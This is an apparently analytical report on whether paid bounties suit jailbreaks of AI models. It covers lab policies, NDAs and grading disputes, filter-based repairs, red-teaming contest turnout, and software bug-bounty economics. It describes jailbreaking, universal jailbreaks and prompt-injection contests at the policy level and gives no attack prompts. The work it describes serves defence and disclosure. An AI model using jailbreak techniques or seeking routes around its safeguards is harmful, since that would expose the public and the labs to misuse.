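Google opened its AI bounty in October 2023 but excluded jailbreaks. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Brown and Jaycox (2024) acknowledge that researchers keep asking Google to include them, but find a jailbreak's impact hard to assess because it usually affects only the user's own session. Their more fundamental objection is that any model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks.

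They also doubt that Google could run such a bounty fairly. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, but it can't reliably tell from the wording whether two prompts exploit the same weakness. If Google paid for every new wording, people could keep producing new ones indefinitely. If it paid once per weakness, its staff would have to work out why each prompt succeeded to determine who reported the weakness first.

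Google still held this position in October 2025, when it said that a reward programme was not "the right format" for problems with a model's content, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google believes such problems need long-term, cross-disciplinary work, so it uses reports from its in-product feedback tools to train the whole model. These tools also record details its safety teams need, such as the model version, according to Google's *How we’re securing the AI frontier*.

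There is a theoretical reason to expect a large supply of jailbreaks. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers them fundamental to machine learning. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), better examples help the model sort requests more accurately, but no model generalises perfectly, so attackers will always be able to get answers to some requests it should refuse. Some twenty years ago, the security researcher Eric Rescorla used a formal model to make a related argument about software.

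The sceptical case comes down to three premises:

5. The stock of flaws is so deep that removing one leaves attackers about as well off as before.
6. Lasting repairs come from retraining or redesign, and a single report contributes little to either.
7. Checking, grading and deduplicating reports takes effort that would buy more safety if the firm spent it elsewhere.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree with Google, but they provide some of the best support for premise 5. They cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. A lab that buys and blocks one jailbreak removes 0.5% of attackers' options if the model has 200 jailbreaks, and 20% if it has five.

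However, it is not obvious whether to count jailbreaks or the weaknesses they exploit. Two hundred jailbreaks built from the same few techniques may depend on only a handful of weaknesses, and fixing one weakness could disable dozens of jailbreaks. Anthropic thinks many of the jailbreaks it has learned of exploit overlapping weaknesses, so it expects that fixing known jailbreaks may also block some that nobody has found.

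This is also the main reply to premise 6. *Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. In the paper's method, a language model writes many variations on a reported jailbreak, and the developer trains a filter on them. On the paper's benchmark, the filter became much better at stopping attacks similar to the examples and also improved against other kinds of attack. It refused only modestly more harmless requests.

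Anthropic tested this approach on about 16,000 prompts left over from an earlier exercise. It split them by date, trained a filter on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another hour or two. But people had written all the prompts before the new filter existed, so the test cannot measure how quickly attackers would find a way around it. Anthropic expects that some attacks will get past such defences entirely and need a different kind of protection.

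Fixes have been slower in practice. In 2025 Anthropic said it could often adjust its filters within one to ten days, but that attacks exposing a deeper problem could take weeks or months to fix. In February 2026 it reported that the jailbreaks it had learned of through its bounty and other outside testing had taken longer to fix than it had hoped, and that it was still working on the latest one. It did not say how long the others had taken. A report can lead to a broad repair, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave say, but Google is right that a repair can require more than a quick patch.

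Broad repairs also get in the way of legitimate users. In Anthropic's test on a set of hard biology questions, the filter blocked 21.5% of harmless prompts, up from 17.9%. The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where defenders and criminals do many of the same things. Anthropic expected the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 to block penetration testing, and even work on bug bounties, until it had better ways to give access only to people it trusts. However many reports a lab has bought, it may reasonably hesitate to block a class of jailbreaks if the only way to do so is to block a class of useful work.

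CNAS does not conclude from its theory that defence is hopeless. It points out that in January 2026 Anthropic reported 1,700 hours of testing in which nobody found a universal jailbreak. A stronger attack method appeared the next month, and in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results concern different companies' systems, so they do not measure a decline, but they suggest that an advance in attack methods can matter more than the number of individual jailbreaks a lab has bought.

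Whether premise 7 holds depends partly on chance. Google's staff sometimes cannot reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a video. Brown and Jaycox explain that the staff may be doing something wrong, the report may be mistaken, or the flaw may appear only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, a tester would need roughly 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Fine-tuning can also make a flaw disappear and come back.

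Yet Google's own AI bounty received more than 140 reports in its first year and paid out over $50,000. About one report in six led a product team to act on the problem, which is similar to the rate across all of Google's bounties. That rate excludes jailbreaks, which Google expects to be harder, but it is evidence against the idea that AI flaws in general are unsuited to bounties.

In 2024 Google planned to offer selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other problems excluded from its bounty program. A grant pays for work on a whole class of flaws whether or not the researcher finds a new one, so nobody has to decide who found a flaw first. Google hoped the research would also yield objective ways to grade and deduplicate jailbreaks, both of which it would need to run a bounty for them.

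### Terms matter more than price

Some problems with reporting flaws would remain even if companies doubled their rewards. For example, a researcher might find a jailbreak that works on models from three companies. One company has no bounty for jailbreaks. Another will pay, but only if the researcher signs an NDA that may forbid warning the third. The researcher also does not know how that company will grade the report, and many companies' usage policies prohibit the testing that found the jailbreak.

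Barton-Cooper and Gleave make the most detailed case of this kind. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release, and says that even with those connections the experience is uneven. Labs listen, but they dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and do not promise to act. The argument has four premises:

8. NDAs, closed entry and unclear grading drive away skilled people whom more money would not bring back.
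9. Secrecy that continues after a fix protects the lab's reputation more than it protects the public, and it can leave other labs exposed.
10. Labs that grade reports about their own models tend to understate how serious the flaws are.
11. Legal risk stops people from testing models or from reporting what they find.

**Secrecy agreements.** Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when the organisation may not pay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar complaints on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, after OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biology bounty. One user with relevant skills wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Others objected that people who sign have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their work. The terms put some people off, but we can't tell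 from these comments how many, or whether those people would have found anything. Anthropic's hundred or so active participants a month all signed an NDA.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that there is a serious reason for secrecy. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, anyone can use it in the meantime. They mention reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons. A jailbreak can also remain dangerous after the first fix, because it may still work on another company's model and the answers it already produced are still harmful. If fixes take longer than labs expect, researchers have to stay silent for longer too.

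Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but would allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed. Researchers could also warn governments and any other lab whose models are affected. These terms would address most of the safety argument for secrecy. People still disagree about how much a general description gives away, since a skilled reader might be able to reconstruct a jailbreak from a hint.

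Anthropic accepts cyber jailbreaks without an NDA, which offers some support for premise 9. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think these terms differ from those of its biology bounty because Anthropic was under outside pressure to show the US government a credible process, not because of the size of the danger. A lab could reply that instructions for a biological weapon need tighter control than most cyberattack techniques do.

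Google's position appears more liberal. It asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish, but otherwise does not try to control what they disclose. Brown and Jaycox sum this up as "we buy bugs, not silence". However, Google gives up less by making this promise than Anthropic or OpenAI would, because it does not buy jailbreaks.

**Grading.** A lab that advertises how well its model held up in outside tests has a reason not to call a jailbreak universal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each lab to publish its criteria in enough detail for a specialist to tell whether a report meets them. They also want anyone whose report is marked down to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If the lab overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision, and the lab would include it in published statistics.

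The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen when there is no agreement on how severe a flaw is. US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model. Anthropic described the flaw as potentially narrow and said it had seen only "verbal evidence", while the government stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. The dispute did not involve a reward. CNAS argues that a standing process would have given the government a more reliable picture of the danger. It proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works for, whether it survives long conversations and tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it.

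Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that the legal safe harbour in many companies' rules may not clearly protect people who test for jailbreaks, because the programmes it covers often explicitly exclude jailbreaks. Google has an exception in its usage policy that lets security researchers, journalists and academics report flaws through the feedback buttons in its products.

Some evidence of flaws is illegal to possess whatever the researcher's intentions, the main example being AI-generated sexual imagery of children. A company's promise not to sue cannot protect researchers from criminal prosecution, so they need guidance on how to report such a flaw without keeping or sending the images. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found such guidance in only one.

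The law may also make companies reluctant to respond to reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of known risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. A developer that never acknowledges a jailbreak report leaves less of a record. This motive is plausible, but no direct evidence shows that it explains any particular developer's silence, and ignoring a serious report could also look negligent in court.

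**A shared place to report.** Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to improve their own terms now and later set up an independent clearinghouse. After an identity check, researchers could submit jailbreaks at any time of year. The clearinghouse would grade each one against a common standard, notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at once, and give the labs a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. The labs would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long fixes took.

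The template is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has passed reports of software flaws to vendors since 1988. CNAS proposes a government version, in which two US agencies would receive jailbreaks, test them on models across the industry and decide when to allow publication. A single collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, whoever ran it. Labs would also have to accept grades they did not control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but outsiders cannot tell how much they share.

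FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in mid-2026, is an early step towards a clearinghouse. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Of the 12 existing systems, three accepted anonymous reports and eight coordinated with other organisations. One form had seven fields and another had 53. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted details such as the exact model version and how the user had accessed it.

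FLARE-AI is meant to satisfy both groups by requiring only six fields and showing further questions only where they apply. It produces a standard report that the researcher can keep or send to several developers and coordinating bodies at once. It does not pay researchers or settle disputes over severity, and it depends on labs to act on what they receive. Mark Jaycox, one of the two Google employees who explained why Google does not pay for jailbreaks, also worked on FLARE-AI. Someone can doubt that bounties suit jailbreaks and still want reports to reach the right people.

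Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has offered a form on which anyone can submit a universal jailbreak for biological threats. Barton-Cooper and Gleave may therefore overstate how few routes exist when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving biological or chemical weapons. According to the Forum post, Anthropic announced the form with no promise of payment, only a promise to reply within seven days to successful submissions. The bounty does offer a reward, but it is not open to everyone.

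### Questions that evidence could answer

The positions conflict on a handful of factual points.

- **If a lab doubles its reward, how many more good reports does it get?** Economists call the answer the supply elasticity, meaning the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in reward. If doubling the reward brings 10% more reports, the elasticity is 0.1. A high figure would support premise 1, and a low one would suggest that labs should spend the money on something else.

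- **How often do two people find the same flaw independently?** If bounty hunters and attackers tend to find the same jailbreaks, each purchase takes something away from attackers, as premise 2 requires. If they rarely do, the stock is probably deep, as premise 5 holds. It would also help to know how many other working jailbreaks fail when a lab fixes one, which bears on premise 6.

- **Who else would pay for a jailbreak or a prompt injection, and how much?** Premise 3 matters only if finders have somewhere else to sell. If nobody else is buying, a lab does not need to match a black-market price, although it may still have to pay people for their time.

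- **Does opening a bounty reduce attacks?** Attack diversion, the drawing of would-be attackers into paid reporting, is the other half of premise 3. A programme could receive hundreds of reports without achieving any, if everyone who reports was law-abiding to begin with.

- **What does a lab spend on each useful report, including the useless ones it has to read?** Premise 7 depends on this total, not on the size of the rewards, and automated tools could change the cost of both finding flaws and checking reports.

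- **When nobody claims a reward, how hard is the model to break?** For premise 4 to hold, an unclaimed reward has to say something about the cost to break, meaning the expected time and money needed to find one working attack. It says much less if the best people refused to take part or if the lab graded successful reports too harshly.

- **Do looser terms bring in better reports, and do they lead to more misuse?** Anthropic could compare its closed biology bounty with its open cyber channel, but the two differ in subject and pay as well as secrecy. A lab would learn more by offering the same reward for the same kind of jailbreak with and without a permanent NDA. It could then see who applied and what they found, and whether anyone used a published method against a model that was still vulnerable.

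## Whether higher rewards bring more and better reports

In July 2024 Google more than tripled its top reward for ordinary security flaws, from $31,337 to $101,010. Over the next six months, outsiders reported over a third more flaws a month than before, and about ten times as many of the kind Google most wanted. No AI lab has published anything as informative about its rewards. Google's figures support premise 1, that money attracts good reports, but much more strongly for the rarest flaws than for the rest.

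### Why the response is hard to measure

A supply elasticity of 1 means that the number of reports rises by the same percentage as the reward. Elasticity is easy to calculate, but it is hard to know whether the reward caused the change in reports. Firms often raise rewards because flaws have become harder to find. A programme that doubles its reward after researchers have found the easy flaws may still get fewer reports than in its first month, and a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that higher rewards discourage researchers. Serious flaws are also rarer and pay more, so a month may have a high average payout only because it had a few serious reports. Researchers can take months to find a flaw, and some will have left another firm's programme to look for it.

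### Google's 2024 increase

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) avoided some of these problems by studying a single large increase in Google's rewards. The researchers work at Google Research, so they had access to the company's private records but were also assessing their own employer. Google had barely changed these rewards since 2013, and the team knew of no major increase at a rival during the study period.

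They counted 957 flaws that 487 researchers reported between January 2023 and December 2024, leaving out duplicates and anything found through grants or special events. They compared these with 367 flaws that 199 researchers reported to two other Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same.

The average rose from 35.38 flaws a month to 48.33, or about 37%. A simple comparison of averages makes chance an unlikely explanation (p = 0.007). A Chow test, which checks whether two separate trend lines fit the data better than one, also found a break in July 2024. But there was weaker evidence for a sudden jump in that month (p = 0.095) or a steeper trend afterwards (p = 0.09). The team points out that a jump may be the wrong thing to look for, since extra effort in July might produce nothing until autumn.

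In October 2024 Google also moved its Cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards, and that announcement, rather than the higher rewards, may have attracted researchers. Cloud flaws had made up roughly 40% of the total. When Wang and colleagues excluded them, the overall increase disappeared, although a large grant that December may have drawn top researchers away from the remaining products. So it is not clear that the higher rewards increased the total number of flaws reported.

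The evidence is better for valuable flaws, which the team defined by tier, severity and merit. A flaw's tier depends on how sensitive the affected system is, and its severity on how much damage the attack could do. Google's reviewers mark exceptionally good reports as high merit. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| Type of flaw | Flaws a month, before and after | Average reward paid, before and after | Elasticity | Cost of each extra flaw |
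|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.38 → 48.33 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 | $11,500 |
| High or critical severity | 9.88 → 15.33 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 | $17,100 |
| High merit | 1.50 → 5.66 | $5,064 → $11,567 | 2.16 | $13,900 |
| Top tier | 0.33 → 3.33 | $7,417 → $16,626 | 7.24 | $17,600 |

Versions of the paper differ on two of these elasticities, giving 0.24 or 0.26 for high-severity flaws and 1.34 or 2.16 for high-merit ones. The statistical uncertainty is much larger than these differences, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.70 to 9.00 for high merit and 2.20 to 32.44 for the top tier. The top-tier estimate is based on about six flaws in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. If researchers had found nine in the earlier period, the elasticity would have been about 4.6. Still, the entire top-tier interval is well above 1, and the top-tier increase passed every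 statistical test and held when Cloud flaws were excluded.

Two features of the data could still distort these figures. Google rewrote its reward table in July 2024 and redefined the tiers, so some of the shift might come from staff labelling flaws differently. The elasticities also use the average reward Google paid, which depends on the mix of flaws as well as on posted rewards. In the two comparison programmes, the average reward paid rose 76% even though posted rewards had not changed.

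### What each extra flaw cost

A higher reward goes to everyone who reports a flaw, including people who would have reported it for the old reward. Getting one more flaw reported can therefore cost much more than the reward its finder receives.

Before the increase, Google paid for 9.88 high-severity flaws a month at an average of $2,292 each, or about $22,600 a month. Afterwards it paid for 15.33 a month at an average of $7,558 each, or about $115,900 a month. It spent an extra $93,200 a month and received 5.45 more flaws, so each additional flaw cost about $17,100, more than twice the new average reward. Over half of the extra money, about $52,000, was spent on higher rewards for the 9.88 flaws a month that Google was already getting.

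This calculation holds only if the higher reward brought in every extra flaw. If half of them would have been reported anyway, each flaw the reward did bring in cost about $32,000.

An extra top-tier flaw cost about the same, $17,600, but that is only 6% above the new average reward for such flaws. The gap is small because Google had been receiving so few top-tier reports that it paid little extra for ones it would have received anyway. A firm can therefore get more for its money by sharply raising rewards for flaws that nobody currently reports than by raising all rewards. Google did roughly this by leaving rewards for the lowest tier unchanged.

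### Who responded

Wang and colleagues also separated flaws found by veterans, who had reported to the programme before, from those found by newcomers. Veterans accounted for much of the increase in high-value flaws. Their overall output did not rise, which suggests that they moved to harder targets instead of working more. The share of flaws in the second-lowest tier fell by about half, which is consistent with that shift.

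The higher reward attracted a few very productive newcomers, who found both ordinary and high-value flaws, but it did not noticeably increase the number of newcomers overall. Most newcomers never find a valid flaw. The number of people who earn money from Google's programmes seems to grow slowly. Google paid 632 researchers across all its programmes in 2023 and, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, more than 700 in 2025.

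The team explains this by distinguishing two kinds of researcher. Incidental researchers come across flaws while using Google's products or look for them as a hobby. They need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but a larger reward does not help them find more flaws. Professionals live partly on bounties and go where the pay is best. Some of Google's productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, which would mean that Google gained partly at those companies' expense.

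### The low elasticity on HackerOne

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, reached an apparently different conclusion. Using HackerOne records from August 2014 to January 2020, which included more than 50,000 valid reports, they estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for the median programme. They concluded that researchers are "largely motivated by non-monetary factors", which favours small firms that cannot pay much.

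Their model predicts a programme's monthly number of valid reports from the logarithm of its average bounty and other features, such as its age and industry. In the main estimate, doubling the bounty adds about 0.55 reports a month, or about 14% for the median programme, which received four. If a firm doubled the median bounty of $367, each additional report would cost it about $3,400, nearly five times the new bounty.

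Sridhar and Ng think they probably underestimated the elasticity because they had no measure of severity. They also corrected statistically for the arrival of new programmes and the time firms take to resolve reports, but not for the bounty itself, so the estimate could be too low if firms raised their bounties when flaws became scarce. Older programmes did receive fewer reports, with one at the 75th percentile of age getting 2.56 fewer a month than one at the 25th, a large drop when the median is four.

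The two studies found similar elasticities for all flaws combined. Google's was 0.21, just above the HackerOne range. Only the Google study could separate valuable flaws from the rest, and the top tier was too small to affect the total much. It made up about 1% of flaws before the reward increase and 7% after, so a tenfold rise in top-tier flaws added only three a month.

HackerOne's managers suspected something similar. They told Sridhar and Ng that new hackers care little about the size of the reward because they want exposure, while the best hackers have other options and respond more to money. The best hackers matter a great deal because 7% of hackers submitted nearly 40% of valid reports. Cutting rewards may drive away these top hackers. Oyama and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who acknowledged that a lower reward makes a programme less attractive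 to some highly skilled professionals.

### What bug hunters want

Researchers may want more money but be unable to find more flaws, so a low elasticity does not prove that they are indifferent to money. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them. In a second survey, 159 hunters rated the resulting 54 factors. The team also interviewed 24 people about their reasons.

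Bug hunters rated money as the top benefit of their work, followed by learning and enjoyment. Reputation came near the bottom, which surprised the researchers. Using a statistical model of the ratings, they estimated that a hunter has only a 53% chance of ranking money above learning, but about a 75% chance of ranking it above altruism.

The interviews help explain why a higher top reward motivates some hunters and not others. Three hunters looked mainly at what a programme paid for low- and medium-severity flaws, because they did not expect to find more severe ones. Three others specialised in severe flaws and cared most about the rewards for those. One hunter looked for programmes that paid nothing, because less competition made flaws easier to find.

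When choosing a programme, hunters cared more about its scope than its reward, scope being the systems and kinds of flaw it covers. Most of those interviewed preferred a wide scope because it gave them more chances to find something. By that standard, OpenAI's biology bounty is unattractive despite its $50,000 reward, because it offers a single narrow challenge on a named model.

The survey also bears on the argument that terms matter more than price. Hunters' biggest complaints were slow or missing replies and disappointing decisions about their reports, which supports the critics of unclear grading. Limits on publication ranked much lower. But hunters highly valued reading other people's published reports, and 18 of the 24 interviewees mentioned learning from them. An NDA may therefore do fairly little harm to the person who signs it while preventing future researchers from learning from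 the report. The survey reached only people who already took part in bounties, so it missed anyone whom NDAs had kept away.

### Why people jailbreak models

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, most of them within weeks of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers and professional security testers, but also an artist, a student and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Breaking a model required only ordinary language, so people with no security training could become good at it.

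The interviewees were motivated mainly by curiosity and fun, and also by some concern about the harm that models might do. One hoped to "help steer things in a direction that is thoughtful and responsible". The interviewees shared their methods freely and took care not to claim credit for other people's ideas.

These people started before any leading lab had opened a jailbreak bounty, so a reward can't have attracted them. The study shows that skilled people will jailbreak models without pay, but not how they would respond to a $50,000 reward. The researchers looked for people who shared their work openly, so they would have missed anyone who sold jailbreaks or kept them private. They also acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal.

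Money may matter more now that there are contests with prizes, but these contests also offer other benefits. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* advertises its weekly challenges as a way to win prize money and to build a public record that leads to paid security work. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail Inject* (2025), a third-prize winner who trained language models for a living said the contest had taught them a lot and made them rethink the importance of safety. Microsoft chose which comments to publish, so this is only an illustration.

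Contests can also bring people into the field long term. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with people who research attacks on language models. Some became interested after entering a competition, and others after seeing users share jailbreaks online. A prize might therefore lead to useful work years later, which a count of contest entries would miss.

The labs' biology bounties require NDAs, so they offer money but very little credit. This should not matter much if jailbreakers resemble the software hunters in Akgul and colleagues' survey, who ranked reputation low. If they are more like the people Inie and colleagues met, who learned by sharing openly, a lab may have to pay extra for their silence, though nobody knows how much.

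### Prize money and turnout in AI contests

Gray Swan's first contest, in September and October 2024, offered $40,000 in prizes for jailbreaks and had 631 participants. Its contest in March and April 2025 tested AI agents and offered $171,800, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). DevContentOps' *AI Agents Crumble Under Real-World Attacks* (2025), a secondary account, reports nearly 2,000 participants. In late 2025 a contest for prompt injections again offered $40,000, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 464 participants.

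Participation seems to have closely tracked the prize money. Between the second contest and the third, the prize pool and the number of participants both fell by about 77%, which would imply an elasticity of about 1. Prize money per participant was $63 in the first contest and about $86 in each of the others.

But three contests are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in more than their prizes. The second lasted a month, while the main part of the third took two weeks. They also covered different kinds of attack, and the field was changing quickly. A prize pool works differently from a bounty because each new entrant reduces what the others can expect to win. In the 2025 agent contest, some of the money went to entrants who broke models quickly or first, so an additional successful attack didn't earn a fixed amount.

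Turnout is also a poor measure of output. The 464 people in the smallest contest held 271,588 conversations with the models and produced 8,648 successful attacks, about 19 each. Gray Swan's *Test Safety at Scale* advertises a network of more than 23,000 people, so most members evidently skip any given contest. A bigger prize might work mainly by persuading a few dozen of the best to spend two weeks on a contest, which would barely change the number of participants.

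### What carries over to jailbreak bounties

No published study appears to have measured how the supply of jailbreaks or prompt injections responds to changes in rewards. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised their jailbreak rewards, but each changed its programme's format or subject matter at the same time. Neither has published how many valid jailbreaks it received before and after the increase.

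OpenAI's November 2026 increase looks more like Google's because it applied across an established programme, but it covers security flaws. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI announced the increase alongside a round of AI-assisted testing with outside researchers. A study of the increase would have to separate the effect of higher rewards from the effect of better tools.

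The top-tier result is probably the closest guide from software to universal jailbreaks. Both kinds of flaw are rare, take a lot of skill to find and earn large rewards, so professionals may well respond to more money. But Google's productive newcomers could start submitting reports right away, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic must accept jailbreakers before they can take part. Because only two labs pay, some of the response may also come from people switching between them. Each lab could then see a high elasticity when it raised its reward, even if the total number of jailbreaks found hardly changed.

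Each extra jailbreak could cost a lot. Suppose a lab would receive four universal jailbreaks a year at $25,000 each and five at $50,000. Its annual spending would rise from $100,000 to $250,000, so the fifth jailbreak would cost $150,000. That might be worth paying if the jailbreak could have helped someone build a biological weapon, but the lab would need to know that the higher reward had prompted the extra report.

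Contests offer an easier way to test the effect of higher rewards. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran its prompt-injection contest six times between late 2025 and August 2026. If it randomly assigned different prizes to similar targets in the same round, it could compare how much skilled effort each target attracted, with the same people, tools and rules.

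## Whether buying one flaw leaves attackers fewer to find

A lab that raises its reward may receive more jailbreaks without making its model harder to attack. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model has 200 working jailbreaks and an attacker has an independent 1% chance of finding each one within a year. The attacker has about an 87% chance of finding at least one. Blocking a single jailbreak barely changes that figure, and blocking a hundred lowers it only to 63%. If the model has only five jailbreaks, the attacker's chance starts at 4.9%, and blocking one lowers it to 3.9%.

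The benefit to a lab of buying a flaw therefore depends on how many others remain and how likely attackers were to find that one. Software researchers have argued about both questions for twenty years.

### Rescorla's argument

Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005) that looking for flaws in released software might do no good. When a vendor announces a patch, criminals learn about the flaw and attack people who have not yet installed the patch. Installation can take months. These public attacks do harm *P*. If a criminal finds the flaw before any researcher does, a period of secret attacks comes first and does additional harm *S*. Eventually somebody notices, the vendor publishes a patch, and the public attacks follow as before.

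A researcher who has just found a flaw can report it or keep quiet, with these results:

| | Nobody else finds the flaw | A criminal finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher reports it | *P* | *P* |
| Researcher keeps quiet | 0 | *S* + *P* |

Reporting the flaw reduces expected harm only when *q*(*S* + *P*) is greater than *P*, where *q* is the chance that a criminal finds the flaw, *S* is the harm from secret attacks and *P* is the harm from public ones. For example, if *S* is a quarter of *P*, *q* has to exceed 80%.

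Rescorla estimated *q* from how quickly researchers were using up the flaws in existing programs. If a program has a limited stock of flaws and people find them in random order, discoveries should slow down as the stock shrinks. Rescorla looked for this slowdown in a US government database of published flaws as of May 2003. None of the four programs tested showed a significant one, including the two with the most flaws, Windows NT 4.0 (111) and Solaris 2.5.1 (106). Rescorla also grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and discoveries clearly declined only for those from 1999. If the stock is not shrinking, it must be so large that a criminal is very unlikely to find any particular flaw. In that case, the main effect of publishing a patch is to start the public attacks.

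Rescorla did find depletion after pooling 1,391 flaws and ignoring a bias that makes old flaws look scarcer than they are. The fitted curve implies that people find about 22% of the remaining flaws each year, so half are found in a little under three years. On this curve, every flaw is eventually found, but most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now. With a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if a criminal's discovery would do at least 12% more harm overall than a researcher's.

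With only a hundred or so flaws per program, a slowdown could have gone undetected, and Rescorla admitted that the evidence was too weak to settle the matter. The argument also covers only new examples of known kinds of flaw, and Rescorla thought that research into new kinds might well be worthwhile.

According to a footnote in the paper, the calculation changes if a vendor can fix flaws without disclosing them, which matters more for AI than it did for software. This was hard when customers had to install patches, because criminals could study a patch to work out what it repaired. An AI lab can repair a model on its own servers for everyone at once, so *P* is close to zero and reporting reduces harm whenever *q* is above zero. The lab only has to decide whether the purchase is worth the money. If a jailbreak has a 10% chance of reaching an attacker who would do $1 million of harm with it,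 buying and fixing it is worth up to $100,000. But *P* matters again if the model's weights are public, or if somebody publishes a jailbreak that also works on another company's model.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla inferred the chance of rediscovery from the rate of new discoveries, but researchers can also count rediscoveries directly. Herr and colleagues describe an early reply to Rescorla by Andy Ozment, who checked how often Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one finder. He found that they did so for just under 8% of flaws, or only 14 cases.

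Two larger studies appeared in 2017. Ablon and Bogart wrote one of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They studied more than 200 zero-days obtained from a private group that looks for flaws. According to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, outsiders discover around 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years. SiliconANGLE (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

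Herr and colleagues instead used the records of four software projects. They counted how many of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, had reports from at least two separate parties. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that the first version of the study had mistakenly included duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing software and repeat reports from the same person. The team then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and published corrected figures in October 2017.

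Atefi and colleagues later collected more than 31,000 reports of all severities on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They separated stable releases, which the public uses, from development releases, which mainly testers use.

| Study | What counts as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A secret flaw becomes public | 5.7% in a year |
| Herr and colleagues | A second party reports the flaw | 12.7% overall: Android 21.9%, Firefox 14.0%, Chrome 10.8%, OpenSSL 3.5% |
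| Atefi and colleagues | A second bug hunter reports the flaw | Stable releases: Firefox 9.3%, Chromium 8.6%. Development releases: Firefox 12.4%, Chromium 4.3% |

### Why the rates differ

Each method misses some rediscoveries. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that Ablon and Bogart counted flaws becoming public, whereas critics of government stockpiling worry about rival spies, who would keep their discoveries secret. Herr and colleagues could count only what people reported, and hardly anyone reports a flaw after the patch is out. A product that takes longer to patch therefore gets more duplicate reports, which might explain part of the difference between Android and Chrome. Records can also be incomplete. In 2014 two teams independently found Heartbleed, a serious OpenSSL flaw, within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit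 only one of them.

The flaws were also of different kinds. Ablon and Bogart thought their collection resembled what a sophisticated government might hold, and such a government presumably keeps flaws that others would struggle to find. A public bug tracker contains many flaws that are easy to find. About a fifth of the rediscovered Chrome flaws had two or more duplicates, and one flaw in the data had eleven.

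Timing probably matters most. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. After three months, the rediscovery rate had reached 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. According to Lawfare, the risk of rediscovery in the RAND data was less than 1% over the first ninety days.

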